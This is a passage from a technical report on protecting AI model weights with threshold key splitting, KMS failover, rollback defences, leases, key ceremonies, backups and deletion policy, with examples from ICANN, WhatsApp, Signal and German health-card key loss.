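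Each holder also has to check the server's attestation independently. If site A checked it and the others trusted A, an attacker who controlled A could obtain every data key. The server group therefore needs a separate attestation for each holder it contacts, with that holder's nonce. The company has to maintain three separate lists of approved programs and processors.

Separate lists make withdrawals safer. If the company forgets to remove its flawed version 12 from C's list, C's partial result is still useless without one from another holder. The withdrawal therefore works as soon as two holders have applied it. An administrator who secretly approves his own program at one site also gains nothing.

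The threshold doesn't protect against the forged attestations described earlier, because a forgery signed with a listed processor's key would pass the checks at all three sites.

### Every server still receives the whole data key

The threshold protects the master key, but each of the 600 server groups still needs a complete data key to load the weights. If each group independently has a 0.01% chance per year of exposing that key (another invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 5.8% a year, far higher than the 0.12% risk for the split master key.

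A stolen data key opens only one checkpoint, so splitting the master key is most valuable for a company with a large archive. For a company with a single model in service, protecting the servers better would probably reduce the risk more.

### A version that works with ordinary HSMs

Commercial HSMs offer little support for threshold decryption. Barbaraci and colleagues note that multi-party key management sometimes uses HSMs, but that companies have more recently done it entirely in software. Moving shares from HSMs into software gives up some physical protection, which offsets part of the benefit of splitting the key.

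The elliptic-curve schemes that performed best in their tests are also vulnerable to a future quantum computer, unlike AES wrapping.

The company can avoid both problems by splitting each data key instead of the master key:

1. When the company encrypts a checkpoint, the encrypting machine divides the data key into three shares, any two of which can recover it.
2. The HSM at each site wraps one share with its own AES master key. The three master keys are unrelated.
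3. The company stores all three wrapped shares beside the checkpoint.
4. A starting server group obtains two shares from two sites and combines them inside its TEE.

The data key is assembled only on machines that need it anyway. A thief needs two master keys to decrypt a checkpoint, so the figures for the 2-of-3 threshold still apply. The HSMs can come from three different manufacturers because they never exchange keys.

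Responding to a theft takes more work in this design than refreshing the shares of one master key. If site A's master key leaks, the company has to recover each data key in a TEE and split it again. It must also replace the master keys at B and C and destroy the old ones, because a thief who later stole either one would have the two keys needed to decrypt any files already taken. For a thousand checkpoints, this work still involves only a few thousand small records. The example company should prefer this design until certified HSMs support threshold decryption that also resists quantum computers.

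### Threshold services already in use

Most published examples come from blockchain companies, which use thresholds because the parties don't fully trust one another. Zama, which builds software for computing on encrypted data, generated a key among 13 organisations in November 2025. The process could tolerate four offline or malicious participants, though all 13 completed it. It took about 55 hours, and each participant sent 10.5 TB of data.

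Those figures are not typical of threshold systems, because Zama's key is for fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data and needs far more complex keys. Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *RSS*, generated keys for ordinary signatures among 40 participants in seconds, and each signature took tens of milliseconds. They ran the participants inside AMD and Intel TEEs, which added little delay relative to the protocol's own. The tests show that the method is fast enough, but they did not include malicious participants or protection against rollback, so its resistance to attack is untested.

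Zama's design also shows how holders can share a weakness. Each of the 13 organisations runs its software in an Amazon Nitro Enclave, and Amazon's KMS releases the organisation's share only to an enclave running approved software. The organisations also refuse connections from any participant that cannot attest that it is running the expected program. Zama says Amazon would have to collude with the operators to break the system, but a flaw in Nitro or in the approved program could affect all 13 at once. In the model above, such shared causes account for most of the risk. An outage at Amazon could also stop many of the organisations at the same time.

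Lit Protocol's *Now Live* announces another production network, which produces signatures in under a second. Its seven operators jointly generated its key on December 17, 2025. *HOT Protocol* (2025) describes a design that uses both Intel and AMD TEEs, so a flaw in one maker's technology need not expose every share. Each holder periodically sends an attestation to a blockchain program that checks it.

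These services show that companies can run threshold schemes with real users, but the descriptions of them come from their operators. None of the services protects model weights, and no frontier developer has published a threshold design for its own master keys.

### NIST's threshold programme

NIST has published work on threshold cryptography since 2019 but has not yet standardised a scheme. In January 2026, it issued a formal call for proposals, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The call covers distributed versions of existing NIST algorithms and new methods that are easier to divide. Submitters must prove that their schemes withstand holders who actively cheat, and discuss ways to recover from thefts spread over time, such as refreshing shares.

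Teams must first submit a short preview and give a talk. According to NIST, the three preview rounds in 2026 drew 60 proposals, about two-thirds of which include signature schemes. Fewer would help with encrypted data keys:

| Proposal | What it would divide among holders |
|---|---|
| MiniMPC and Maestro | AES |
| Amber and Adamas | Decryption based on lattices, a type of mathematics thought to resist quantum computers |
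| THQC | Decryption with HQC, another method designed to resist quantum computers |

The two AES proposals most closely match how the example company wraps its data keys. They would let several holders perform AES together without any of them having the whole key. But AES is harder to divide than the calculation in the example above, because its steps do not combine as simply as powers do.

NIST will set deadlines for complete submissions only after the third preview round. Each submission must include a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. After public analysis, NIST plans to describe the schemes in a report that may recommend further steps. In its call, NIST promises only reference material, not a standard, although Barbaraci and colleagues describe the work as standardisation. A company that needs certified hardware in the next few years should therefore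 plan to use ordinary HSMs.

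## Automatic failover and what it does to confidentiality and integrity

Whether a company runs replicas or divides its keys, a key holder will sometimes stop responding, and another has to take over its work. People can arrange this failover by hand, or software can do it within seconds. But software at another site can't tell whether a KMS has crashed, is behind a broken link, or has been disconnected by an attacker, because it gets no reply in any of these cases.

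Suppose each site in the example company has an HSM and a KMS that can unwrap data keys. One of the three KMSs, the leader, accepts changes to the key policy. If site A's KMS stops, site A's servers can request their data keys from site B. If the leader stops, another KMS can become leader, but two KMSs might then issue conflicting policies.

### Conditions for a safe failover

Failover preserves confidentiality if the standby is as hard to rob or mislead as the holder it replaces. It preserves integrity if every site accepts the same history of policy changes and log entries. In practice, the company has to meet five conditions:

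| Condition | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The standby is as well protected as the primary | An attacker disables the primary and robs the standby |
| The company has already enrolled the standby | Staff enrol a device in a hurry, and it may be the attacker's |
| The standby applies the current policy | It releases keys to a program that the company has withdrawn |
| Nobody can make the standby skip attestation | Anyone who can cause an outage can obtain a key for his own program |
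| Only one history of policy and log entries can be valid | Two sites approve different programs, and the log no longer shows what happened |

If the company enrols the standby in advance, a failover only redirects requests, without copying a master key. Otherwise, an engineer might have to clone the key onto a spare HSM during an outage and could easily forget to check that the spare is genuine. The servers also need to store the certificates of all three KMSs, so that an attacker cannot answer a redirected request with their own KMS.

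### Attackers who cause the outage on purpose

Suppose the company keeps an emergency KMS at a cloud provider, with the master key held in ordinary software. An attacker who can't break the HSMs at the three sites could cut the sites' network links and wait for the servers to fail over to the emergency KMS. If the emergency KMS is always online, the attacker can target it without causing an outage first. The company should protect every standby as if it were in daily use, or keep the master key off it.

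The offline KMS that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest would be a safer standby, but only if a person has to connect it. With automatic failover, an attacker could bring it online by causing an outage.

Identical HSMs share firmware flaws. According to NIST control text reproduced by myctrl.tools, when mechanisms are similar "the additional protection may be illusory", because an attacker can defeat one after another. If one HSM raises a tamper alarm, the others should therefore stop releasing keys until a person has investigated. If an HSM only loses contact, software can handle it without waiting for a person.

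Attackers can also interrupt a certificate check instead of a KMS. Before a machine uses its Nvidia chips, its software checks with Nvidia's servers whether Nvidia has revoked any of the chips' certificates. If the network blocks that request, the software can fail closed and refuse the chips, or fail open and accept them. If it fails open, anyone who can block the connection can bring a revoked chip back into use. The NIST control in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* requires organisations to define in advance what state a component fails into.

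Engineers who care most about availability often prefer systems to fail open, meaning that requests still go through when a check breaks. In June 2025, a quota rule with blank fields crashed the software that checks requests to Google Cloud. Google's databases had copied the rule to every region within seconds, so the regions failed together. One of Google's planned fixes was to make the check fail open. That is reasonable for a usage quota, but if a KMS released keys whenever its attestation check crashed, an attacker could get the keys by crashing the check.

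The Google outage is also a reason to roll out policy changes gradually. The company can send a new approval to one site and wait an hour before sending it to the others, but it should send withdrawals of approval to every site immediately.

During a long outage, managers may ask for an emergency bypass that turns attestation off. An attacker could cause the outage, then wait for someone to use the bypass or trick an engineer into using it. In its notes on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of delay where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. An outage of a commercial AI service will rarely meet that condition. An emergency procedure may reroute requests but should not change which programs can receive a key.

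Another NIST control, described in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, covers failures such as lost communications. It calls for alerting operators with specific instructions, which can include doing nothing. Doing nothing may be the right choice when a KMS fails, since server groups that are already running do not need the KMS.

### Two leaders at once

Suppose site A is the leader, policy 57 is in force, and the link between A and the other two sites fails. Site B receives nothing from A for ten seconds and takes over. A reviewer at B then withdraws the flawed version 12 of the loading program, which creates policy 58. Staff at A don't know that B has taken over. They approve two routine changes, which become A's own policies 58 and 59.

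When the link returns, the replicas apply the earlier rule and reject any policy with a lower number than their current one. A's policy 59 therefore replaces B's policy 58 at all three sites, and version 12 is approved again. Nobody attacked the system, but anyone who knows how to exploit version 12 can now obtain the data key.

Majority agreement prevents this. A change takes effect only after two of the three sites have stored it. While A is cut off from the other two, its changes have to wait, but B and C can still make changes. Any two majorities share at least one site, and that site will not accept two different policies with the same number.

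The company also needs epochs, because A's KMS may have frozen rather than lost its link, and it could resume an hour later and finish sending an old change. When B becomes leader, the sites raise the epoch from 4 to 5 and from then on reject any message marked with epoch 4. The receiving site has to make this check at the moment it stores the change. It isn't enough for A to check its own epoch before sending, because A may freeze between the check and the send.

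A similar fault caused a large Amazon outage in October 2025. Several independent programs, used for reliability, updated the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. One program checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but was then delayed while another program applied a still newer plan. The system did not check the plan's age again at the moment of writing, so the delayed program overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, leaving the database without any addresses.

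With two sites, a majority means both of them, so the failure of either one blocks all policy changes. The company can add a third voter that stores the policy and the log but has no master key. This improves availability without creating another copy of the key that a thief could steal.

Ordinary majority agreement assumes that members may crash but do not send false messages. A compromised site could vote for both A and B, giving each a majority. Protocols that tolerate one compromised member need at least four members. The company can also run the voting software inside an HSM or TEE, which makes it harder to corrupt. Because two people sign every policy, a compromised site can't forge one, but it might bring back an old one.

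A site can withdraw a program without waiting for a majority. Each site can keep a list of withdrawn programs that staff can add to but not delete from. When the link returns, the sites combine their lists, and the order of the entries doesn't matter. If the company withdraws a program by mistake, it has to build and approve a new version.

### Old policies restored from disk

A KMS that runs in a TEE usually saves its policy as an encrypted file on the host's disk. An attacker who controls the host can't read or alter the file, but can replace it with an older copy and restart the machine. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes this rollback attack, which works like the restored checkpoint discussed earlier.

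The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can rise but never fall. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains how a program uses it. Each time the program saves its state to a file, it raises the counter and stores the new value in the file. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the file contains 57 and the counter reads 58, the program can't tell whether someone restored an old file or the power failed after the counter rose but before the new file was saved.

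It is safer to raise the counter before saving the file and treat any mismatch as an attack, although a crash between the two steps will then cause a false alarm. Saving the file first would avoid this, because the program could accept a file that is one step ahead of the counter. But an attacker could then stop the machine between the two steps, restore file 57 and let the KMS produce a different file 58, giving him two valid versions to choose from. With a single KMS, a false alarm could cause a long outage, but a company with three can fetch the current policy from another site.

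Hardware counters are slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured 13 increments per second with the counters on Intel's SGX platform, while counters stored in files were about 100,000 times faster. Thirteen per second is more than enough for a key policy that changes a few times a day. If the company also incremented the counter for every log entry, restarting 200 groups would take an acceptable 15 seconds or so instead of two.

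Wear may matter more. *CRISP* (2024) describes the counters in Trusted Platform Modules, security chips found in many computers, as slow and short-lived. It favors a protected area in eMMC flash memory, whose counters last much longer. Some HSMs also have counters. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites the documentation for one in Thales's ProtectServer. If each site's HSM has a counter, the company can use these counters for the policy number.

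A counter normally belongs to one machine, and this makes failover harder. If site A's KMS fails, site B can't read A's counter to check whether A's saved file is current. There are two ways around this:

- The counter value can move with the program. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents TALOS, which transfers the value to the new machine and stops the program if it does not load correctly. This suits a planned move, but a machine that has already failed can't hand anything over.
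- Several machines can keep the counter together. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes ROTE, a system that does this by agreement and is faster than hardware counters. ROTE keeps the values in the machines' memory, and *Trust Management as a Service* notes that its protection is considered weaker than that of hardware counters.

The example company has three sites that agree on a policy number, so a restarting KMS can get it from the others. But rollback can also defeat majority agreement, which assumes that members keep what they have stored. Suppose B and C store policy 58, which withdraws version 12, while A is disconnected and still has policy 57. Site C then loses power, A reconnects, and an attacker restarts B from an old file with policy 57. A and B now form a majority that treats policy 57 as current.

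A counter in B's HSM would still read 58. Site B could then refuse to vote or release keys until it has policy 58 again. Any signed copy of that policy will do, so B doesn't have to wait for C. The company should therefore archive each policy outside the three KMSs.

The log needs similar protection. Each site can number its entries, include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, and regularly send the latest number and hash to the other sites. If site C later produces a different entry 412, someone has restored an old state and rewritten the log.

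### Revoking access during a network split

No protocol can guarantee both uninterrupted key release and immediate revocation while the KMS's sites are disconnected, so the company has to choose between them. Suppose site C loses its links to A and B, and a server group at C then requests the data key with a valid attestation for version 12. C's KMS can't check whether A and B have withdrawn version 12 since the links failed. Releasing the key may give it to a withdrawn program, while withholding it may keep an approved server offline.

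A lease limits how long a disconnected site can keep releasing keys for a withdrawn version. Site C may release keys for five minutes after its last contact with a majority, and it renews this permission every minute. If the last renewal is at 14:00 and a reviewer withdraws version 12 at 14:01, C stops releasing keys at 14:05 at the latest. Five minutes after any withdrawal, the company knows that every site has either applied it or stopped releasing keys.

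The cost depends on the length of the lease. The table assumes that site C's links are down for three hours and that 1% of its 200 groups restart each hour, somewhat more than the weekly restarts assumed earlier:

| Lease | Longest delay before a withdrawal takes effect | Groups at C that have to wait | Groups that have to wait if C also loses power after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | About 6 | 200 |
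| 1 hour | 1 hour | About 4 | 200 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | None | None, if the KMS can still prove its lease after restarting |

The site cache described earlier is in effect a 24-hour lease. The example company should probably use a five-minute lease and let staff extend it. Two people at site C could call two people at another site, confirm that nobody has withdrawn a program, and extend the lease by an hour. They should place the call themselves, to known numbers, because a false message could otherwise keep a withdrawn program in use.

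Five minutes is still long enough for a large theft, since an HSM can unwrap the data keys of a thousand archived checkpoints in about ten seconds. The lease should cover only the model in service, so that a disconnected site can't unwrap the archive's keys.

The lease also depends on a reliable clock. An attacker who controls the host might slow the KMS's clock, or freeze the KMS just after it has checked its lease and resume it an hour later. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* mentions T-Lease, a research design for leases that programs in a TEE can trust. If the HSM has its own clock, the company could also have the HSM refuse requests after the lease expires. Site C should count the five minutes from when it sent the renewal request, because the reply may have been delayed.

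A 2-of-3 threshold prioritises revocation and needs no lease, because site C can't release a data key on its own. However, every group that restarts at C has to wait until a link returns, even in the first five minutes.

### How much automation the company needs

Fast failover matters less for a KMS than for many other services, because running server groups already have the weights in memory. Suppose one KMS serves all three sites, 1% of the 600 groups restart each hour, and the KMS fails for three hours. By the end of the outage, about 18 groups, or 3% of capacity, are down. If a power cut restarts a whole site just as the KMS fails, another 200 groups go down.

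| Response to the failure | Groups stopped by ordinary restarts | How long a site's 200 groups stay down after a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three hours for repairs | About 18 | 3 hours |
| A person switches to a standby within 30 minutes | About 3 | 30 minutes |
| Software switches within one minute | Fewer than 1 | 1 minute |

On an ordinary day, automatic failover therefore saves about three groups from waiting up to half an hour for a person on call. That benefit is too small to justify a weaker standby or an automatic bypass. Automatic failover helps the company much more when a whole site restarts. The company should plan specifically for that case, since the power cut that stops the servers may also stop the local KMS.

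Some automation carries no security risk. When the KMS stops responding, the company's deployment software can postpone all planned restarts. If most of the 18 groups were restarting for updates and only 1% of all groups crash each day, about one group would stop in three hours with this measure in place. It doesn't involve any keys or policies, and it is probably the best place to start.

Servers can also safely try another site's KMS automatically if it meets the five conditions. Software can choose a new leader if a majority takes part and the epoch rises. People should still decide whether to enrol a new key holder, connect an offline KMS, extend a lease or resume after a tamper alarm. These decisions can give an attacker access to a key, and the outage figures show that the company can usually tolerate a half-hour wait for them.

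### Services that run agreement inside protected hardware

WhatsApp's Backup Key Vault, which stores the keys to users' encrypted message backups in HSMs, has to keep enforcing its security rules through failures. According to WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021), a user retrieves the key with a password, and the vault makes the key permanently inaccessible after a certain number of failed attempts.

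That limit would be useless if failover could reset the count, so in this system an integrity failure leads directly to a confidentiality failure. If the vault allowed ten attempts and a standby started again from zero, an attacker who could trigger failovers would have unlimited guesses. If a network split produced two leaders, each with its own count, the attacker would have twenty.

The vault copies its data across a group of replicas and keeps running as long as a majority are online. WhatsApp uses five data centres so the vault can survive two failures at once, such as a broken replica and a disconnected data centre. WhatsApp divides users' records among several such groups, so each holds only part of the data. Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* (2021) calls reliable operation one of the product's core challenges because WhatsApp had more than 2 billion users.

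The user's app also checks that it is connected to a genuine vault. WhatsApp builds the public key of each group of HSMs, called a fleet, into the app. Messenger must be able to use new fleets without an app update, so the HSM's response includes the public keys. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) explains that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs these keys and Meta countersigns them. Cloudflare also logs every set of keys. Meta expects to deploy a new fleet no more than once every few years, and it now promises to publish evidence that it has deployed each one securely.

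The example company could use the same method to tell servers which KMSs are genuine. If it builds the KMS certificates into the loading program, each new certificate changes the program's measurement, and reviewers have to approve it again. A list signed by two separate teams avoids this.

Most of what the public knows about the vault comes from its operator. WhatsApp did commission an outside assessment, on which three NCC Group consultants spent 35 person-days, according to *Public Report* (Fernick, 2021). That is a modest effort for a system this important, and it came almost five years before Meta announced the new way of distributing fleet keys.

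Signal, another messaging app, has a comparable service called Secure Value Recovery, which lets users recover account data with a PIN and limits the number of guesses. Signal runs Raft, a widely used majority-agreement protocol, inside TEEs so that the operator of a machine can't reset the guess count by restoring an old file. A newer version, SVR3, also divides each secret among three types of TEE at different cloud providers, so a flaw in one type does not expose the secret.

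Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework is open-source software for building services of this kind. Its machines run in TEEs and use a protocol based on Raft to maintain a shared ledger. The ledger contains the application's data and its rules, including which program versions may join. Consortium members change those rules by vote. A KMS built this way would keep its policy changes and its log in one agreed history.

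Signal's and Microsoft's designs depend on attestation, so an attacker who forges an attestation might join the group and receive its secrets, unless people must also approve each new member. If the example company's master key stays in HSMs, the attacker could interfere with the policy but could not copy the key.

The example company also needs agreement less often than WhatsApp. WhatsApp's vault needs agreement on every password attempt because each attempt changes a count. Releasing a data key does not change the policy, so the company needs a majority only for policy changes and lease renewals. To enforce a strict limit across all sites, such as 300 keys a day, it would need a majority for every release too.

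### What the SL5 draft leaves open

The SL5 draft covers little about failover so far, and Thiergart and colleagues list "redundancy architectures for fail-closed encryptors" among their open questions. By the earlier estimate, a connection through the two encryptors that the draft requires is down for about 17.5 hours a year. If the company uses five-minute leases, it will notice this downtime.

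One possible answer is a second pair of encryptors in parallel. If the two pairs fail independently, they are down together for only about two minutes a year. Both pairs should use the same two suppliers, so that an attacker still has to break both suppliers' products. With four different suppliers, the attacker could target the weaker pair. The switch between pairs must never route traffic around a single broken encryptor, because the data would then cross the network with only one layer of encryption.

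Version 0.1 of the draft, from March 2026, takes controls from ten families in NIST's catalogue. Contingency planning, which covers backups, alternate sites and recovery, is not among them. Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft as partial and limited to measures that take years to prepare. They intend the full standard to build on existing US government baselines, which already include contingency planning. But a second protected site also takes years to build, and availability is one of the draft's stated objectives, so the task force has good reason to address contingency planning early. The draft does include a question about how far separate protected areas should share power, cooling and fire suppression, which affects whether they fail together.

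Gekker and colleagues likewise do not discuss spare modules or failover in their plans for the secure weight module. They do ask for firmware updates and key rotation that neither break attestation nor create "windows of vulnerability". The same requirement should apply to failover, since a spare module with outdated firmware could receive the weights when the main one fails.

The company would have to enrol its spare modules in advance and keep their firmware up to date, but it wouldn't have to load the weights into them until they are needed. At the loading speed assumed earlier, an empty spare would need about 400 seconds to take over. While on standby, it adds no extra decrypted copy of the weights for a thief to attack.

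## Backing up keys, surviving their loss and rehearsing recovery

Failover works only while at least one key holder still has the master key. If an administrator at the example company accidentally deletes the master key instead of an old test key, HSMs that synchronise automatically will copy the deletion to all three sites, making every checkpoint unreadable. A faulty firmware update or a malicious employee could have the same effect.

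The company therefore also needs an offline backup, a copy of the master key that no command sent over a network can reach. In the earlier model, three replicas had about a 0.10% chance per year of losing every copy, almost entirely from causes that hit all three at once. An offline backup would survive most of those causes. It cuts the yearly risk to about 0.002% if it restores the key 98 times out of 100, but only to 0.05% if nobody has tested it and it works half the time.

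### Why the backup is often the weakest copy

A backup is outside the KMS's controls. A thief who collects enough backup cards and the file they decrypt can load the master key into his own HSM and unwrap data keys without passing attestation or leaving a log entry. He might also copy the cards and put them back, and the company may not look at them for a year.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. In the conference talk *Care and Feeding of HSMs*, security engineer Pelis (2025) described a smart card that someone overwrote months before the team needed it. In another case he described, a typing mistake led to a lockout that wiped every key.

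### Creating and backing up the key

Companies usually create important keys in a key ceremony, an event at which people follow a written script in front of witnesses. The example company could run one like this:

1. An engineer who did not write the script rehearses it with a test key.
2. On the day, staff leave their phones outside a room with no network connection, and a camera records everything.
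3. Witnesses compare the HSM's serial number and seals with the purchase records, and its firmware with the manufacturer's published hash.
4. The HSM generates the master key and displays a short fingerprint of it, which the witnesses write down.
5. The HSM generates a separate backup key and divides it among five smart cards, any three of which can recover it. Each card goes to a different custodian, who sets a PIN.
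6. With three custodians present, the HSM exports the master key, encrypted with the backup key. Staff save this file on several drives.
7. Three custodians restore the master key to a second HSM. It has to show the same fingerprint and unwrap a test data key. The other two custodians then repeat the test with one of the first three, so that every card has worked once.
8. Staff erase any HSM that will not go into service. The custodians seal their cards in numbered bags, and everyone signs the record.

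With a separate backup key, the company can replace its master key by making a new encrypted file, without issuing five new cards.

The company should store the cards in three buildings away from its data centres, with two cards in each of two buildings and one in the third. A burglar who empties one building then gets at most two cards, and a fire in one building leaves at least three. The company should keep the encrypted file at yet another site.

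The shares on the cards need refreshing, like the shares of a split master key. If thieves have a 1% chance per year of copying any given card, refreshing the shares yearly cuts their chance of collecting three matching shares out of five within ten years from about 0.75% to about 0.01%.

If the company splits each data key among three unrelated master keys, as suggested earlier, each master key needs its own custodians and vaults. Otherwise, three people could rebuild all three master keys, and the split would add no protection. Any two master keys are enough to decrypt, so backing up two of them could be enough.

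A five-year-old backup of a master key is as good as a new one because the key never changes, but restoring an old backup of the key policy can cause the rollback problem described earlier.

### ICANN's custody of the internet's root key

The best-documented key ceremonies protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers to prevent forgery, and these signatures all lead back to one root key signing key (KSK). ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names, keeps the private half of this key, and the machines that check the signatures, called validating resolvers, have the public half.

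ICANN keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia, and normally alternates between the sites for about four ceremonies a year. Each site therefore gets a realistic test about every six months. When ICANN set up the system in 2010, it assigned seven volunteers from the internet community to each site, and any three of them could activate the HSM. Another seven held shares of the key that encrypted the backups, and recovery needed five of them.

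A ceremony normally produces about three months of signatures, so ICANN does not need the key between ceremonies. In February 2020, a safe at the California site would not open and a locksmith had to drill it, which delayed the ceremony by four days. Internet users noticed nothing because the signatures from the previous ceremony were still valid.

The pandemic then made it hard for volunteers to travel, so they had to attend ICANN's ceremonies remotely. For the ceremony in April 2020, several volunteers sent staff the keys to the boxes that contained their cards. Staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that the next ceremony could wait. ICANN kept the system running, but its staff temporarily had both the HSMs and the cards that were supposed to stop them from using the HSMs alone. The example company should decide before an emergency whether it would ever allow this.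 It could instead choose custodians who live close enough to drive.

ICANN has just replaced the root key for the second time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | ICANN generates a successor, KSK-2023, which it later abandons |
| April 2024 | It generates KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2025 | It publishes KSK-2024 so that resolvers can learn to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 starts signing in place of KSK-2017 |
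| 11 January 2027 | ICANN plans to revoke KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | It plans to remove KSK-2017 |

These dates come from *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page by IANA, the ICANN department that manages the key. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN dropped KSK-2023 because support for its HSMs was ending, and generated KSK-2024 on another manufacturer's devices. Before the switch, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had recognised the new key. JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, reports in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN said on 15 October the switch had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems.

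The long overlap makes the change safer. KSK-2017 remains valid until January, so ICANN could in principle go back to it if KSK-2024 failed. IANA plans to publish future keys about two years before they come into use, so it could switch to them early in an emergency.

### The health card key that erased itself

Germany lost the root key for its electronic health card in July 2009 because an HSM deleted all its keys and nobody had made a backup. Secorvo (2009), a German security consultancy, reported in its newsletter that a power supply problem had triggered the HSM's defence against attack, which deletes the keys by design.

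Gutmann (2009) pointed out in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* that the operators could no longer sign new certificates or revoke existing ones. D-TRUST, the company running the system, had to create a new root key. The card was still in testing, and Kelm (2009), replying on the same mailing list, noted that the operators put the damage at "a few hundred test cards". gematik, the company responsible for the card, announced that the security mechanisms had been effective. The tamper protection had worked, but it had destroyed the root key.

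The example company should give its HSMs separate power supplies, because two HSMs on one faulty supply might both erase their keys. It should also load a test key into a spare HSM and lower the voltage to see whether it erases the key.

De Weger (2009) argued that losing a signing key is annoying and perhaps costly but not a security problem, because the operator can create a new one and distribute its certificate. This argument does not apply to a master key, because a new master key cannot unwrap data keys that were wrapped with the old one.

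The company has both kinds of key and can treat them differently. If it loses the key that signs its manifests, it can sign them again with another. It could therefore follow IANA's example by creating a standby signing key in advance and putting the public half in its loading program. It then wouldn't need to back up the signing key, so there would be one fewer copy to steal.

### Deleting a key on purpose

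Cloud services usually delay deleting a key in case the request was a mistake. Amazon's KMS disables the key at once and destroys it after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, which the customer sets. An administrator can cancel the deletion during that period.

The delay before a key is deleted helps only if somebody notices the scheduled deletion in time. With 86 restarts a day, a server group would request the disabled key within about 17 minutes on average, and the failed request would raise an alarm. But an archive key may go unused for months, so a 30-day wait could pass without any sign of trouble. The company should set off an alarm whenever anyone schedules a deletion. It should also block waits shorter than 30 days, because an attacker would otherwise choose a seven-day wait.

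Disabling a key is quick and reversible, so one person should be able to do it. Deleting a key should require two people and the full waiting period. If intruders are about to seize one site's HSM, it makes sense to let staff erase it immediately, provided they have confirmed that another holder still has the key.

A waiting period in the KMS does not stop someone who can reach the HSM itself from destroying the keys. An HSM administrator can usually erase it with one command, and a burglar can erase it by opening the cover. The keys can then be recovered only from a backup in another building.

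Companies may also delete a key to retire a model. This is much easier if each model has its own master key and its own set of backup cards. To delete the key, the company erases it from every HSM and destroys the cards. Destroying three of the five cards would be enough in principle, because the other two can't recover the key, but a custodian may have made a copy.

If several models share a master key, the company must either find and delete every copy of the retired model's wrapped data keys, including those on old tapes, or move the other models to a new master key and destroy the old one. In either case, it must also stop the server groups that hold the model in memory and erase any cached data key. Deleting the keys does not stop a thief who has already decrypted the weights from using them.

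Instead of deleting a retired model, a company could encrypt it, as OpenAI did with a deactivated model after the July 2026 incident, then move the key offline and decide later whether to destroy the key.

### An attacker who deletes keys for ransom

An attacker with permission to decrypt can ask the KMS to unwrap the data keys of all thousand archived checkpoints, save the unwrapped keys, and then delete the master key at every site. If the company has no backup, the attacker has the only usable copies of the data keys and can demand a ransom for them.

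An offline backup gives the company time to recover. If engineers postpone all planned restarts, crashes take down only about 41 of the 600 server groups in a week. Bringing three custodians together within a day is fast enough, unless the attacker can also cut the power to a site.

The attacker still has the data keys after the restore, so the company also has to re-encrypt its checkpoints with new keys. It would have to do this even if it paid him, since he can keep a copy of whatever he sells back.

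KMS administrators should have no access to the backup. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts might find out where the cards are or cancel the vault contract.

### Whether to keep an unencrypted copy

Restoring an encrypted backup requires cards, PINs and usually one manufacturer's hardware. Schiller (2009) concluded from experience that if the only copy of a key is in a vendor's HSM, the vendor effectively owns the key. The company might therefore consider keeping a last-resort copy that needs no other key, such as the master key printed on paper or the decrypted weights on a drive in a vault.

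An unencrypted copy of the weights would survive the failure of everything else, but a thief could use it immediately. Suppose retraining and a theft would each cost the company $200 million, and the copy has a 1% chance per year of being stolen. The expected loss from theft is then $2 million a year. Even without any offline backup, the 0.10% chance of losing every key costs only $200,000 a year, so the unencrypted copy makes the company worse off. A theft probably costs more than retraining, because the thief keeps the model for good.

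A plain copy could make sense for a less valuable model. For example, it adds little risk if the company plans to publish the weights next month. It would also make sense if the company could reduce the yearly theft risk to well below 0.1%.

Schiller found a compromise for the root key of a US network of universities. His team generated the key on an ordinary computer, which was the scheme's weak point, then loaded it into two HSMs and split the raw key into five shares, any three of which could recover it. Five people each kept a CD containing thousands of copies of one share and the source code of the recovery software. Recovery did not require a particular HSM, and a single stolen CD revealed nothing about the key.

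If each of five shares has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of thieves getting three is about 0.001% per year. The thefts would not be independent if a state had identified the custodians and could send a team after each one. RAND's SL5 rules out recovering a lost key, so even the encrypted backup described here would not comply. A company that faces ordinary criminals could reasonably use Schiller's method, but one that aims for SL5 has to accept that it may need to train the model again if it loses a key.

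Most companies can reduce their dependence on the vendor more cheaply by keeping a spare HSM of the same model in storage, erased and unplugged, and testing it at each ceremony. The HSM in one of Pelis's stories cost $15,000. Cloning the key onto the spare in advance would save time in an emergency, but it would add another device that holds the key, and Gutmann recalled that one manufacturer's cloning method proved "not very secure" when someone reverse-engineered it. The company also has to replace its HSMs before their support ends, because it needs a working old device to unwrap the data keys so that the new one can wrap them again.

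### Drills

A company has to use its backups and failover to learn whether they work. It should rehearse each failure with a test key first, then with the real key when usage is low. Some drills should be unannounced, because staff who know the date may quietly fix problems beforehand.

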